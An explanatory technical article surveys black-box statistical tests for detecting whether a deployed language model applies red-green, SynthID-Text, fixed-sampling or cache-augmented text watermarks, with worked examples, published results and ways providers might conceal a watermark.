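# Testing from outside whether a language model carries a red-green watermark

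## Red-green watermarks and what an outsider can ask about them

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's provider adds to the model's answers so that software can later recognise them as machine-written. Readers do not notice it. The kind discussed here adds no hidden characters and only makes the model favour some words over others that would have worked about as well. In the best-known family, red-green watermarks, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at every step, and the model picks green words somewhat more often than it otherwise would.

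Anyone with the key can check a text for the watermark by counting green words. People without the key can only send prompts to a deployed model and read its answers, and they may want to work out from those answers whether the provider watermarks the model.

### From logits to green tokens

A language model generates text one token at a time. Each token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 tokens or more. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A sampler then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

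*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a red-green scheme that changes the logits before the softmax. The software hashes the previous token together with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which colours a share γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and samples as usual.

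Adding δ to the scores of green tokens has more effect when the model has several likely next words. With δ = 2, a common setting, if two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word instead starts with a 99% chance, it still has about 93% afterwards. A simpler version of the scheme bans red tokens outright, which could forbid "Obama" after "Barack", whereas adding δ lets near-certain words through. As a result, predictable text, such as code or a memorised passage, carries little of the watermark.

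To check a text, the holder of the key recomputes the colours at each position and counts. Ordinary writing should land on green about γ of the time, so for a text of T tokens with G green ones the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In one example from the paper, with γ = 0.25, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, compared with the 9 expected by chance. That gives a z-score above 7, and a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁴ that someone without the key would have written a passage with so many. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested a threshold of z = 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. They caught 98.4% of marked 200-token passages at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

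The context length, h, is the number of preceding tokens that go into the hash. The version just described, called LeftHash, uses one. A given token is therefore always followed by the same green list, so an observer with enough output could learn the lists for common tokens. A second variant, SelfHash, comes from the same group's follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). It uses three preceding tokens plus the candidate token itself, so some papers give its context length as 3 and others as 4. Longer contexts make the colouring harder to learn but more fragile, since under the simple rule editing one word also recolours the next h positions. SelfHash reduces this fragility by seeding from the smallest of several hashes, so editing one token in the context often leaves the colouring unchanged.

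In both variants, once the key is set, the context alone determines which tokens get the boost. Outside testing relies on this property. The text before the context, which the literature on outside tests calls the prefix, does not affect the colours, although it may well affect what the model would have written without the watermark.

### SynthID-Text, a relative

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark that matters most in practice. Google DeepMind built it for Gemini, and Anthropic has based Claude's watermark on it. At first it looks different from a red-green watermark, because it leaves the logits unchanged and changes how the next token is sampled.

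A hash of the last four tokens and the key again supplies a seed. Keyed functions use the seed to give every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. The sampler draws candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners are paired again for the next round, until one token remains. With three rounds, or layers, the tournament starts from eight candidates. The published experiments mostly use 30 layers, which would take about a billion candidates, but an equivalent calculation on the probabilities avoids having to draw them.

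Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), the announcement of the open-source version, recommends 20 to 30 secret numbers for these scores. Each number is a "key" in the software, but together they make up one watermark key. The code is public, but checking text from somebody else's model also requires that model's secret numbers.

Unlike the original red-green scheme, SynthID-Text samples the next token normally if the current context has already occurred and been watermarked. Without this repeated-context masking, the same bias could apply many times within an answer and push the model into repetitive loops. In the standard configuration, the list of used contexts is reset for each answer.

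SynthID-Text has no fixed δ, and a token's advantage varies with its scores and its competitors. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, still count it as a red-green scheme for testing. This is sound because, with the key held constant, a given context favours the same tokens each time it comes up afresh, regardless of the prefix.

### Is this text marked, or is this model?

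Keyed detection uses the watermark's key to check whether a single document came from the marked model. Providers have good reason to keep the key secret, because anyone who has it can imitate the mark. A court or newspaper that wants to check a document must therefore ask the provider and accept the reply.

*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes TTP-Detect, a method for letting a trusted third party test text for a watermark without receiving the key. This auditor can query the model with the watermark on or off. The auditor feeds in the opening of the disputed text, collects 16 continuations with the watermark and 16 without, and measures which group the text resembles more. A smaller model, which the auditor has already trained on pairs of marked and unmarked text, helps to distinguish the two groups.

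On news-style text from the model Llama-3.1-8B, a randomly chosen watermarked passage scored higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one 99.8% of the time under the red-green scheme and 93.8% of the time under SynthID-Text. On a second collection of longer passages, the figures were 99.3% and 89.6%. *VOW* (2026) proposes a cryptographic method for the same purpose. The auditor submits disguised token pairs and receives their colours, along with a proof that the provider used the key it had publicly committed to.

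Both arrangements need the provider's help, and both assume that the provider has a watermark. The presence test checks whether the model applies a watermark at all, without the key or the provider's help. *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models* (Tang, Uberti and Shlomi, 2023) was the first paper to separate the two problems explicitly. A positive result doesn't show where any particular document came from. However, the tester can choose the prompts and repeat them as often as the budget allows, and this repetition is decisive.

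### Why repeated answers give a fixed key away

A single marked text is almost useless as evidence without the key. Nearly every position in it has a different context, and so a different colouring, and the reader sees only one word drawn from each. Suppose the watermark raises a word's chance from 50% to 88%, and the word appears. It would have appeared half the time without the watermark. The holder of the key can add up the weak evidence from hundreds of such words because the key shows which words the watermark favours at each position.

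Suppose the outsider gets the same context to occur in a hundred separate answers. If the two words are equally likely, each should appear about 50 times, give or take 5. A count of 88 is far outside that range. Thousands of answers, spread over well-chosen contexts, together provide evidence about the model that no single answer does.

By the same reasoning, a watermark can be distribution-preserving and still be detectable. Such a watermark leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, as SynthID-Text does in its usual configuration. Several other designs offer a similar guarantee, and their inventors have often claimed that it makes the watermark undetectable. Gloaguen and colleagues quote one group's aim of making it "impossible for users to discern" whether a watermark is there.

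A one-layer tournament shows where the inference fails. Suppose two words each have a 50% chance. The sampler draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score. If the key gives the first word a 1 and the second a 0, the first word wins unless both candidates are the second word, so its chance is 75%. If the scores are reversed, its chance is 25%. If the scores are equal, as they are for half of all keys, its chance stays at 50%. Averaged over all keys, the first word's chance is exactly 50%, as guaranteed.

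But the provider uses a single key rather than averaging over keys, and under that key this context yields 75% (or 25%, or 50%) in every fresh answer. Further layers tend to strengthen the preference. Repeated-context masking does not remove it when the list of used contexts is cleared between answers, because the context then counts as new in each answer.

Dathathri and colleagues define the guarantee in several strengths, choose one that covers a single answer, and acknowledge that it somewhat reduces the variety between answers. Remembering used contexts for longer would extend the guarantee across several answers, but it would take more computation and make keyed detection somewhat less effective. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) make the same point about distribution-preserving schemes in general, noting that repeated answers to a prompt grow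 more alike under one fixed key. A watermark can therefore be unnoticeable to someone who reads one answer and still be discoverable by someone who asks ten thousand times. How discoverable it is depends on the provider keeping to one key or a few.

### Who wants to know

The question has become more pressing since August 2026, when the transparency obligations in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect. Providers of generative AI must now mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, and an auditor may want to confirm that a provider who claims to watermark its model does so. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can check very little of what providers say about their deployed watermarks, and they consider this a worse governance failure than any flaw in the watermarks themselves.

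Users also have reasons to test for a watermark. Many objected to the Claude watermark because they thought it would spoil code or secretly identify them. With a presence test, they could find out whether a watermark was there, but not whether either worry was justified. Measuring its effect on quality requires comparing marked and unmarked output. Nemecek and colleagues think that only an audit from inside could establish whether a provider gives each customer a separate key.

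There are also people the provider would rather not tell that its model carries a watermark. Knowing this is a first step toward removing or forging the watermark, and it may lead others to switch to a model without one. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge this but published their tests anyway, because they judged that providers and legal authorities need realistic expectations of how easily outsiders can discover a watermark.

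### What the tester has to work with

Their setting deliberately limits the tester to writing the prompt and reading the text of the answer. The tester cannot control temperature or any other sampling setting, and cannot see the model's probabilities. The model is instruction-tuned, like those behind public chatbots, so the tester cannot write the start of its answer and have it continue from there. Any context has to be produced through a request. Most importantly, the tester has no copy of the same model without the watermark.

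The last restriction is the most severe, as earlier work by Tang and colleagues shows. The first of their three tests prompts a model a thousand times for a random number between 1 and 100 and compares the distribution of replies with that of an unmarked copy. It needs only text, and on Flan-T5-XXL it could be very sensitive. Two unmarked samples gave an average p-value of 0.80, while a weak watermark with γ = 0.1 and δ = 1 lowered it to about 4 in 10 million. With γ = 0.75, the test failed at every strength they tried on that model, presumably because boosting most of the numbers at once changes the distribution little. But the test needs an unmarked copy, and comparing today's model with last month's is a poor substitute because an ordinary update also shifts the replies.

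Their second test looks at the average gap between logits in order of size. It needs the logits as well as a comparison.

The third test does not need the comparison. It averages the logits over many prompts that begin differently but end in the same words. The shared ending keeps the context, and therefore the green list, the same, while the averaging evens out other variation. If the model is watermarked, the distribution of the averaged logits then has two peaks. The test worked on Alpaca-LoRA at δ = 5 and above, but only at δ = 7 and above when the prompts came from a single collection of text. It would have missed a watermark with δ = 2, the value used in many published red-green experiments. It also needs the full set of logits, which commercial services seldom show.

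Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, an audit of Claude, notes that the same obstacle rules out relying on other plausible signs of a watermark, such as a slight loss of skill at following instructions. Each is a difference from the unmarked model, which the outside auditor has never seen. Models also strongly favor some words even without a watermark. If a model picks "mangoes" from a list of four fruits 88% of the time, the cause may be the watermark key or a preference the model already had.

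A presence test in this setting therefore has to get its baseline from the marked model itself, and the red-green design makes this possible. If the model naturally tends to choose mangoes, that tendency should stay roughly the same when the few tokens just before the choice (the context) change. A watermark's green list, however, changes with every new context and does not depend on the earlier text (the prefix). A tester can compare the model with itself by varying the context and the prefix separately.

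## How the test for red-green watermarks works

To make this comparison, Gloaguen and colleagues ask the model thousands of times to finish a short sentence with one of four fruits. Between requests, they change either the beginning of the sentence or the few tokens just before the fruit.

### The prompt and the grid

A typical prompt asks the model to complete "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. "I bought" is the prefix and the run of 3s is the context. The model repeats the sentence before adding a fruit, which puts the digits in its own output directly before the choice, where the watermark will hash them. The run must be at least as long as the watermark's context length, h. The tester does not know h, so the prompt repeats the digit H times, where H is a guessed upper limit on h. The prompt also shows a sample answer with a fruit that is not on the list, to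 avoid steering the choice.

The tester first tries several lists of fruit until the model stops giving the same answer every time. Ten prefixes with different verbs and nine different digits then give a grid of 90 cells. The tester collects 100 answers for each cell, or 9,000 in all, not counting answers that ignore the instruction. The tester then records how often the most common fruit, say mangoes, appears in each cell.

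### How a watermark moves the choice

In each cell, the test converts the share p of answers that name mangoes into a logit, log(p/(1−p)). Gloaguen and colleagues model this logit, for a word x after prefix t₁ and context t₂, as

l(t₁, t₂) = x⁰/T + δ′(t₂) + ε′(t₁, t₂).

The first term is the model's underlying preference for the word at temperature T, the middle term is the watermark's shift, and the last is noise that varies from sentence to sentence. The shift depends only on the context. It equals +δ/T if x is the only green word on the list, −δ/T if x is red and at least one other word on the list is green, and 0 otherwise.

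Suppose the temperature is 1, δ is 2 and the model would choose "mangoes" 40% of the time without a watermark. If only "mangoes" is green, the watermark multiplies its odds of 40 to 60 by e², about 7.4, and its share rises to 83%. If "mangoes" is red and its three rivals are green, the watermark divides the odds by the same factor, and the share falls to 8%. The logit of the share moves from −0.4 to 1.6 in the first case and to −2.4 in the second.

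The three-value rule simplifies the intermediate cases. For instance, if mangoes and one of three equally popular rivals are both green, the rule gives no shift, but the share of mangoes actually rises to 61%. Large shifts are still common enough for the test to work. At γ = 0.25, a context colours mangoes red and at least one rival green about 43% of the time, and only mangoes green about 11% of the time. Of nine contexts, roughly four should lower the share of mangoes and one should raise it.

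A red-green watermark can make a model produce "mangoes" less often after 7777 than after 4444 with all ten verbs, because its hash covers the digits and nothing before them. An unmarked model is unlikely to show this pattern across all ten verbs, though it may produce "cherries" unusually often after "I picked" or give odd output after "I ate 7777".

### From the grid to a p-value

The test first subtracts the median logit of each row, which removes each verb's overall effect on how likely the model is to choose mangoes. It then estimates the standard deviation of the noise, σ̂, and flags cells more than 1.96σ̂ below the median as "red" and cells more than 1.96σ̂ above it as "green". For each context, it counts the red flags and the green flags and keeps the larger count. The test statistic, S, is the largest of these counts minus the smallest. With ten prefixes, S can range from 0 to 10.

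The invented grid below has only four prefixes and five contexts. Each entry is the percentage of 100 answers that chose mangoes. The key colours mangoes red and the alternatives green after a run of 3s.

| Prefix | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 | 5555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I bought | 41 | 38 | 8 | 42 | 40 |
| I ate | 52 | 49 | 12 | 50 | 47 |
| I picked | 29 | 33 | 5 | 30 | 31 |
| I chose | 60 | 57 | 17 | 62 | 61 |

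Gloaguen and colleagues define σ̂² as the median, over prefixes, of the variance across contexts. Here σ̂ is about 0.91 and the threshold is 1.78. The four logits in the 3333 column are 1.95 to 2.10 below their row medians, so the test flags all of them as red. Every other logit is within 0.15 of its row median. The 3333 column therefore has a count of 4, the other columns have 0, and S = 4.

The test shuffles the cells of the grid 10,000 times and recalculates S each time to see how often chance produces a value as extreme as 4. If the watermark has no effect, the cells are interchangeable and this should happen often. Four low cells placed at random in twenty positions would all land in the same column only about once in a thousand times.

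The paper defines the p-value as the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the share of shuffles that reach the observed S. If no shuffle reaches it, the p-value is about 0.0005. The pseudo-code in the appendix returns the share itself instead, which may be why the paper's tables contain many p-values of 0.000.

The test is less reliable on a smaller grid. When Desyatirikov cut the grid to three prefixes and three contexts, the test found a watermark in only about two thirds of trials, even with exact probabilities in every cell. A grid that small has too few distinct arrangements for any one of them to look rare.

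### Two estimates of the noise

The released code calculates σ̂ differently from the paper's description, taking the standard deviation across prefixes within each context and then the median of those standard deviations over contexts. In the invented grid, this gives a σ̂ of about 0.56, a threshold of 1.1 and the same four flags.

The two versions give different results when the watermark shifts more columns. Suppose that mangoes is also the only green word after 5555, so its logit there rises by 2 in every row. The paper's estimate measures variation across contexts, so it counts the watermark's shifts as noise. The threshold rises to about 2.8, and the test flags nothing. The code's estimate hardly changes, because all the cells in a column shift together, and the test flags both columns. However, the code's estimate includes the natural differences between prefixes, so the test loses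 sensitivity if the choice depends strongly on the verb.

Desyatirikov added SynthID-Text to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, and scored the same data both ways. The code's version gave the maximum, S = 10, with p = 0.0005, and the paper's gave S = 5 with p = 0.0047. Both detect the watermark, but a weaker one could be detected by only one version. The paper's version is usually more cautious, but in one check with longer numbers it wrongly flagged the unmarked model (p = 0.009) when the code's did not. A tester therefore needs to choose a version of the estimate before seeing the data, and a reported p-value means little unless the report names the version used.

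The code also subtracts a slightly different minimum when it computes S. This makes no difference as long as at least one context has no flags.

### Results on seven open models

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the test on Mistral-7B, four Llama models, Yi1.5-9B and Qwen2-7B. They gave each model eight red-green watermarks in turn, using either LeftHash or SelfHash with δ at 2 or 4 and γ at 0.25 or 0.5. For each combination, they reported the median p-value over 100 repetitions and five keys.

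The median p-value was below 0.05 in 54 of the 56 combinations and 0.000 in 47. On unmarked models, the median never fell below 0.149, and the test wrongly detected a watermark at most 5% of the time, as a test at the 5% level should. Watermarks from the other two families studied did not trigger the test.

The estimated cost of the test is $2.43 at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices from November 2024, assuming a nine-by-nine grid. The ten-by-nine grid would cost about $2.70, which is still consistent with the paper's summary of "below $3".

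Medians hide how often a single run fails, and a tester who has paid for one grid has a single run. The appendix tables give the share of runs that detected the watermark, and four combinations stand out:

| Model and watermark | Median p | Detected at 5% level | Detected at 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, LeftHash, δ = 2, γ = 0.5 | 0.014 | 54% | 10% |
| Llama2-70B, LeftHash, δ = 4, γ = 0.5 | 0.020 | 64% | 29% |
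| Qwen2-7B, LeftHash, δ = 2, γ = 0.25 | 0.117 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B, SelfHash, δ = 4, γ = 0.5 | 0.179 | 0% | 0% |

In all other settings on the Mistral and Llama models, the detection rate at the 5% level was at least 82%. The four lower rates were not limited to weak watermarks, since two occurred at δ = 4. Gloaguen and colleagues do not explain them. The lower rates may be due to chance, because the result depends on how each key colours four words after nine digits, and only five keys were used.

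Three more apparent failures, on Yi1.5-9B, are probably a misprint. Gloaguen and colleagues' table for the 5% level lists a detection rate of zero for three watermarks on that model. Yet the median p-value for all three is 0.000, which is impossible if no run gave a p-value below 0.05. The table for the stricter 1% level also shows detection in every run. The suspect row is identical to the Qwen2-7B row in the 1% table, so someone probably copied the Qwen2-7B row into the wrong place.

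Sampling is another source of error, because the p-value treats the frequencies from 100 answers as exact probabilities. Gloaguen and colleagues checked its effect on Llama2-13B by repeatedly redrawing answers from those already collected and taking the median p-value. They found the results reliable with 100 or more answers per cell. They did not apply this correction to their main results because it would have taken too much computation.

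### Estimating δ and h

After a positive result, the tester can estimate δ from the same answers. The tester fits a model in which each fruit has a natural logit for each prefix and gains a fixed bonus wherever the test flagged it as green. The best-fitting bonus is an estimate of δ/T, so the tester needs to know the temperature T to recover δ. With enough answers, the method recovered values of δ from 0 to 4 on LeftHash watermarks.

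Finding h takes new queries. The tester puts a different digit in front of the run, as in "I bought 73333", and varies that digit. If the run is shorter than h, the extra digit falls inside the context and changes the colours. Once the run is long enough to push the extra digit out of the context, changing it no longer affects the choice of fruit. This took about 5,000 queries for LeftHash and 50,000 for SelfHash, and gave the right answer on all three models tried. Gloaguen and colleagues left estimating γ to later work.

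The paper and its code also use different rules here. The paper's rule compares each run length with the one before it, while the code's compares each with the shortest. On a SynthID-Text watermark with h = 4, Desyatirikov obtained 4 with the paper's rule and 5 with the code's.

### Key pools and SynthID-Text

A provider might try to obscure the pattern by drawing a key at random from a pool for each answer. Suppose that, after 3333, two of three keys cut the share of mangoes from 40% to 8% and the third leaves it unchanged. The average share is then 19%, which is still far from 40%, and it is the same for every prefix. Gloaguen and colleagues tried pools of three keys on three models, with both LeftHash and SelfHash, and every median p-value was below 0.0001. Larger pools should bring the average closer to the unmarked share, and using a fresh key for every answer would remove the pattern.

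The test also detected SynthID-Text on Google's open model Gemma-7B, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 repetitions. For SynthID-Text, the run of digits had to be exactly as long as the context, whereas for other red-green watermarks it can be longer.

The reason is repeated-context masking. Suppose the context is four tokens long, the length that Dathathri and colleagues used, and the model treats each digit as one token. If the model writes "I bought 33333", the four tokens before the fifth 3 are 3333. The software watermarks that step and records 3333 as used. The four tokens before the fruit are also 3333, so the software treats them as a repeat and samples the fruit, the only word the test measures, without the watermark. With four 3s, the context 3333 first occurs just before the fruit, so the watermark applies.

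Desyatirikov reproduced this on Qwen2.5-3B. The test detected the watermark with three or four digits but not with five (S = 0). Three digits were enough because a space token, the same in every cell, filled the fourth place. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest estimating h before running the test on this kind of scheme.

### Six conditions

Desyatirikov lists what must hold for the test to work:

1. The choice of fruit must be uncertain within each cell. If the model nearly always says mangoes after "I ate", the watermark has little to shift. The published rule for choosing a list looks only at all answers together, so it can accept a list on which each prefix has its own fixed favourite.
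2. The watermark's context must fit inside the run of digits. If it reaches back into the prefix, the colours change with the verb and the columns disappear.
3. For SynthID-Text, the run must match the context length exactly.
4. The key must stay the same across answers, or come from a small pool.
5. The unmarked model must not itself prefer certain fruits after certain digits.
6. The watermark must be active at the word the test measures.

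A small change in wording can violate the fifth condition. Desyatirikov rewrote the prompt to ask for a number made of, say, four copies of the digit 3, instead of spelling the number out. On unmarked Qwen2.5-3B, the average choice then varied twelve times as much from digit to digit, and the test falsely detected a watermark (S = 6, p = 0.0007). Naming the digit had apparently made the model associate digits with fruits. A low p-value therefore shows that the choice depends on the context, but not necessarily that the model has a watermark.

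Gloaguen and colleagues discuss the first five conditions or build them into their model, but they do not state the sixth, which is also hard to check from outside. A null result could mean either that there is no watermark or that the provider's software skips the position the test examines.

### Why more queries do not always help

Even if all six conditions hold, the watermark may be too weak to find. Desyatirikov varied the number of tournament layers in SynthID-Text on Qwen2.5-3B and simulated 30 tests for each setting. With one layer, 7% of tests detected the watermark at 100 answers per cell and 13% at 1,000. With two layers, 87% detected it at five answers per cell and all did at ten. With nine layers, three answers per cell were enough.

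More answers make the percentage in each cell more precise, but the model's percentages still differ between sentences that use "I bought" and "I picked". The noise estimate σ̂ includes those differences, so the threshold settles at a fixed level however many answers the tester collects. A single tournament layer can raise a word's probability from 40% to at most 64%, or lower it to 16%, which are logit shifts of about 1.0 and 1.3. If the threshold is 1.5, the test will not reliably flag cells with shifts of this size.

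The test has this limit because it counts flagged cells. A statistic that averaged the shifts over prefixes could detect weaker watermarks if the tester used more prefixes as well as more answers.

The test usually succeeded even when the model had little uncertainty about which word to choose. Desyatirikov measured this uncertainty in bits, where an even choice between two words is one bit. With nine layers and a temperature low enough to leave only 0.26 bits per choice, the test succeeded in 93% of trials at ten answers per cell. At 0.19 bits, it succeeded in 87%. More answers did help in this case, and at 100 per cell the test succeeded every time.

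## Tests for other watermark designs, and attempts to hide a watermark

The grid of fruits and digits only works if the watermark favours the same words each time the same context appears. Two other families of watermark don't do this, and Gloaguen and colleagues designed a separate test for each. *Can Watermarked LLMs Be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single test for all of them.

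### Fixed-sampling watermarks

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known fixed-sampling watermark. The watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random numbers that the sampler uses. In one version, the sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, in an order set by the key. Each segment's length equals its token's probability. The sampler then picks the token whose segment contains the next number in a secret sequence. The sequence has a fixed length, k, and each answer starts at a random position in it and returns to the beginning after the last number.

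To anyone without the key, the secret numbers look random, so a single answer shorter than the sequence follows the model's ordinary probabilities. Whoever holds the key checks a text by lining it up against the sequence, allowing for inserted and deleted words. The red-green test does not detect this watermark, because the share of mangoes is an average over all the starting positions and does not depend on the digits.

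What gives the watermark away is repetition. If two answers to one prompt start at the same position, the sampler applies the same numbers to the same probabilities and produces the same text. Even an open-ended prompt therefore has at most k different answers. The chance that a given starting position never comes up in n answers is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, so the expected number of distinct answers is

R(n) = k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

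For 1,000 queries, this gives about 251 distinct answers with k = 256 and 791 with k = 2,048. An unmarked model should give 1,000 if the answers are long enough.

Gloaguen and colleagues collected 1,000 answers of 50 tokens each to the prompt "This is the story of". They kept a running count of distinct answers and used the Mann-Whitney U test to compare it with the count for a model that never repeats itself. The test checks whether the values in one list tend to be lower than those in another. Across seven models, the median p-value was between about 10⁻¹²⁵ and 10⁻⁶⁰ for k = 256, and between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.004 for k = 2,048. Every run detected the watermark at the 1% level, at a cost of about $0.28.

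These p-values should be treated with caution because the Mann-Whitney test assumes independent observations, and successive values of a running count are not independent. The test would also give p < 0.05 for an unmarked model that repeated itself steadily in about one answer in twenty, so the tester has to choose a prompt and a length that make natural repeats very rare. Gloaguen and colleagues found that repeats decrease exponentially with length, and that a little over 200 tokens should eliminate them even at a temperature of 0.4.

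A provider could lengthen the sequence, but in simulations the test reached full power with fewer queries than the sequence has entries. A longer sequence also slows keyed detection. Liu and colleagues measured 38 seconds per text at k = 420 and 194 seconds at k = 2,048.

There are easier ways to evade the test. Liu and colleagues tried a variant in which the secret numbers only shift the probabilities and the final choice is an ordinary random draw, which removes the limit of k answers. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the distinct-answer test gave p = 1.0 at temperatures of 0.5 and above, while keyed detection stayed about as accurate as before at 0.7 and above.

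*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) removes the limit by letting the sampler jump at random to one of the next d entries in the sequence at each step. With d = 2, a 50-token answer has about k × 2⁵⁰ possible paths, so counting distinct answers should no longer work. Detection with the key is also faster, though slightly less sensitive on short texts. It takes about 8 seconds for a 256-token text, compared with 2,040 seconds for the paper's own implementation of the original scheme.

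### Cache-augmented watermarks

Cache-augmented watermarks use the key and the context, as red-green ones do, but they also store each context and leave the next word unmarked if that context appears again. *BiMark* (2025) explains that using a context only once keeps the watermark's random choices independent of one another. Repeated-context masking in SynthID-Text does this within one answer. The cache in these watermarks covers many answers, from one user or all users, and the provider empties it from time to time.

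One such scheme, γ-reweight, uses the key and context to shuffle the vocabulary. It lays the tokens' probabilities along a line in that order, discards the first half of the line and doubles what is left. Suppose the model would choose mangoes 60% of the time and cherries 40%. If mangoes comes first, it covers the line from 0 to 0.6, so only the last 0.1 remains, which doubles to 20%. If mangoes comes second, it fills the entire remaining half, so its probability becomes 100%. The two orders are equally likely, so the average over keys is still 60%, as designed.

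DiPmark is a gentler version of γ-reweight with a strength setting, α. At α = 0.5 the two are identical, and at α = 0.3 the 60% option's chance becomes 30% or 90%. In a third scheme, δ-reweight, the key and context determine the word, so the option's chance becomes 0% or 100%.

The cache gives the tester a baseline that no other watermark provides, because the model answers with its natural probabilities once a context is in the cache. Gloaguen and colleagues ask the model to write a long random string and then choose between two fruits. The string fixes the context and is so unusual that no other user will have put it in the cache. They discard the first answer, which fills the cache, and use the next 75 to estimate how often the model picks each fruit without the watermark. They then collect 75 more, emptying the cache before each one, to estimate the same rates with the watermark.

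Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large between the two counts if the underlying share is the same in both phases. In the example above, mangoes might appear 45 times in the first phase and 15 in the second, a gap that would arise by chance about once in a million tries.

At the 5% level, the test detected δ-reweight in every run on all seven models. Detection rates for DiPmark at α = 0.3 and for γ-reweight were at least 94% on four models and 78% to 88% on Mistral-7B and Llama2-70B. On Llama2-13B they were only 56% for DiPmark and 62% for γ-reweight. This may be partly because the model favours one fruit even without a watermark. If a model already picks one fruit 90% of the time, γ-reweight can only change that to 80% or 100%. The test also gave false alarms in up to 10% of runs on unmarked models, though the rate was close to the expected 5% in most settings.

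In these experiments, the cache was empty whenever the second phase required it. A real tester has to wait for the provider to clear a shared cache, but can get around a personal one by switching accounts or flooding it with other requests. If the cache still holds the string, both phases measure the natural share and the test misses the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that a provider can't keep contexts for very long, because more and more text would go unmarked.

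Dropping the cache does not hide the watermark either. Without the cache, the watermark favours the same words each time a context recurs, and the red-green test detected all three schemes on the three models tried, with p-values of 0.000.

### Water-Probe

All these tests require the tester to guess the family of watermark in advance. Water-Probe, the test by Liu and colleagues, relies on a property the families share. Under one key, a watermark should shift the answers to two similar questions in the same way.

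One question asks for a country with many inhabitants, and the other asks for a country with a large area. In the first version of the test, the model must begin its answer with a fixed phrase such as "D seven tiger" and then name a country. The phrase supplies the context, so changing it has the same effect as changing the key. Liu and colleagues used 50 phrases and collected 200 answers for each.

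A fixed phrase doesn't work on a fixed-sampling watermark, because the watermark's effect depends on the starting position in the secret sequence, not on the context. In the second version, the tester therefore asks the model to make up its own phrase from a random letter, a number and an animal. The secret numbers determine those choices too, so most answers that begin "A one cat" come from the same starting position. The tester then groups the answers by phrase.

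For each question and phrase, the test ranks the countries by how often they appear. It then takes two phrases and records, for each question, how far each country moves up or down the ranking between them. If India drops from first to third for both questions, that suggests a watermark. The score is the cosine similarity between the two questions' lists of movements, averaged over all pairs of phrases. It is 1 if the movements match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

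On nine open models, the first version of the test gave an average score of 0.03 both to unmarked models and to those with fixed-sampling watermarks. Three red-green variants averaged 0.37 to 0.42, and DiPmark and γ-reweight averaged about 0.55. The second version gave unmarked models 0.03, red-green variants 0.25 to 0.32, and the two fixed-sampling schemes 0.42 and 0.73. It needs at least 10,000 answers, whereas the first needs only 1,000.

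The test computes z = (score − 0.1)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation over three repetitions. Liu and colleagues treat a z between 4 and 10 as moderate confidence and anything above 10 as high confidence. But a standard deviation from three values can easily be far too small, which inflates z, and one reported z exceeds 12,000. A z of 4 is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be under a normal distribution, where chance produces a z at least that high about 3 times in 100,000.

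The second version detected every watermark in the main comparison, including ones that would otherwise need different tests and the tilted fixed-sampling variant that the distinct-answer test missed. Its weakness is that it assumes the phrase itself doesn't influence the answer. If "tiger" makes a model more likely to answer "India", it will do so for both questions, and an unmarked model will score above zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and subtract 0.1 to allow for it. One unmarked model scored 0.09, so a model with stronger word associations could exceed the allowance. The red-green test is open to the same error, as Desyatirikov's false alarm showed, though digits are probably less strongly associated with fruits than animals are with countries.

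Water-Probe also cannot detect a watermark that uses one green list for every context, because there are no two keys to compare. For that case, Liu and colleagues compare the model's answers with those of other models. This worked on the models they tried, but they concede that the method cannot distinguish a watermark from an ordinary bias. With GPT-2 as the only comparison, an unwatermarked Llama2-7B had a z-score of 14.

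### Switching the watermark off part of the time

The simplest way to hide a watermark is to apply it less often. If a context cuts the share of mangoes from 40% to 8%, and the provider leaves every second answer unmarked, the tester sees 24%, still well below 40%. On Llama3-8B with every second answer unmarked, the red-green test still gave median p-values of 0.000, and the distinct-answer test gave 0.001 even at k = 2,048. Only the cache test became much weaker, with p-values of 0.028 for DiPmark and 0.058 for γ-reweight. The provider also can no longer recognise half of the model's answers.

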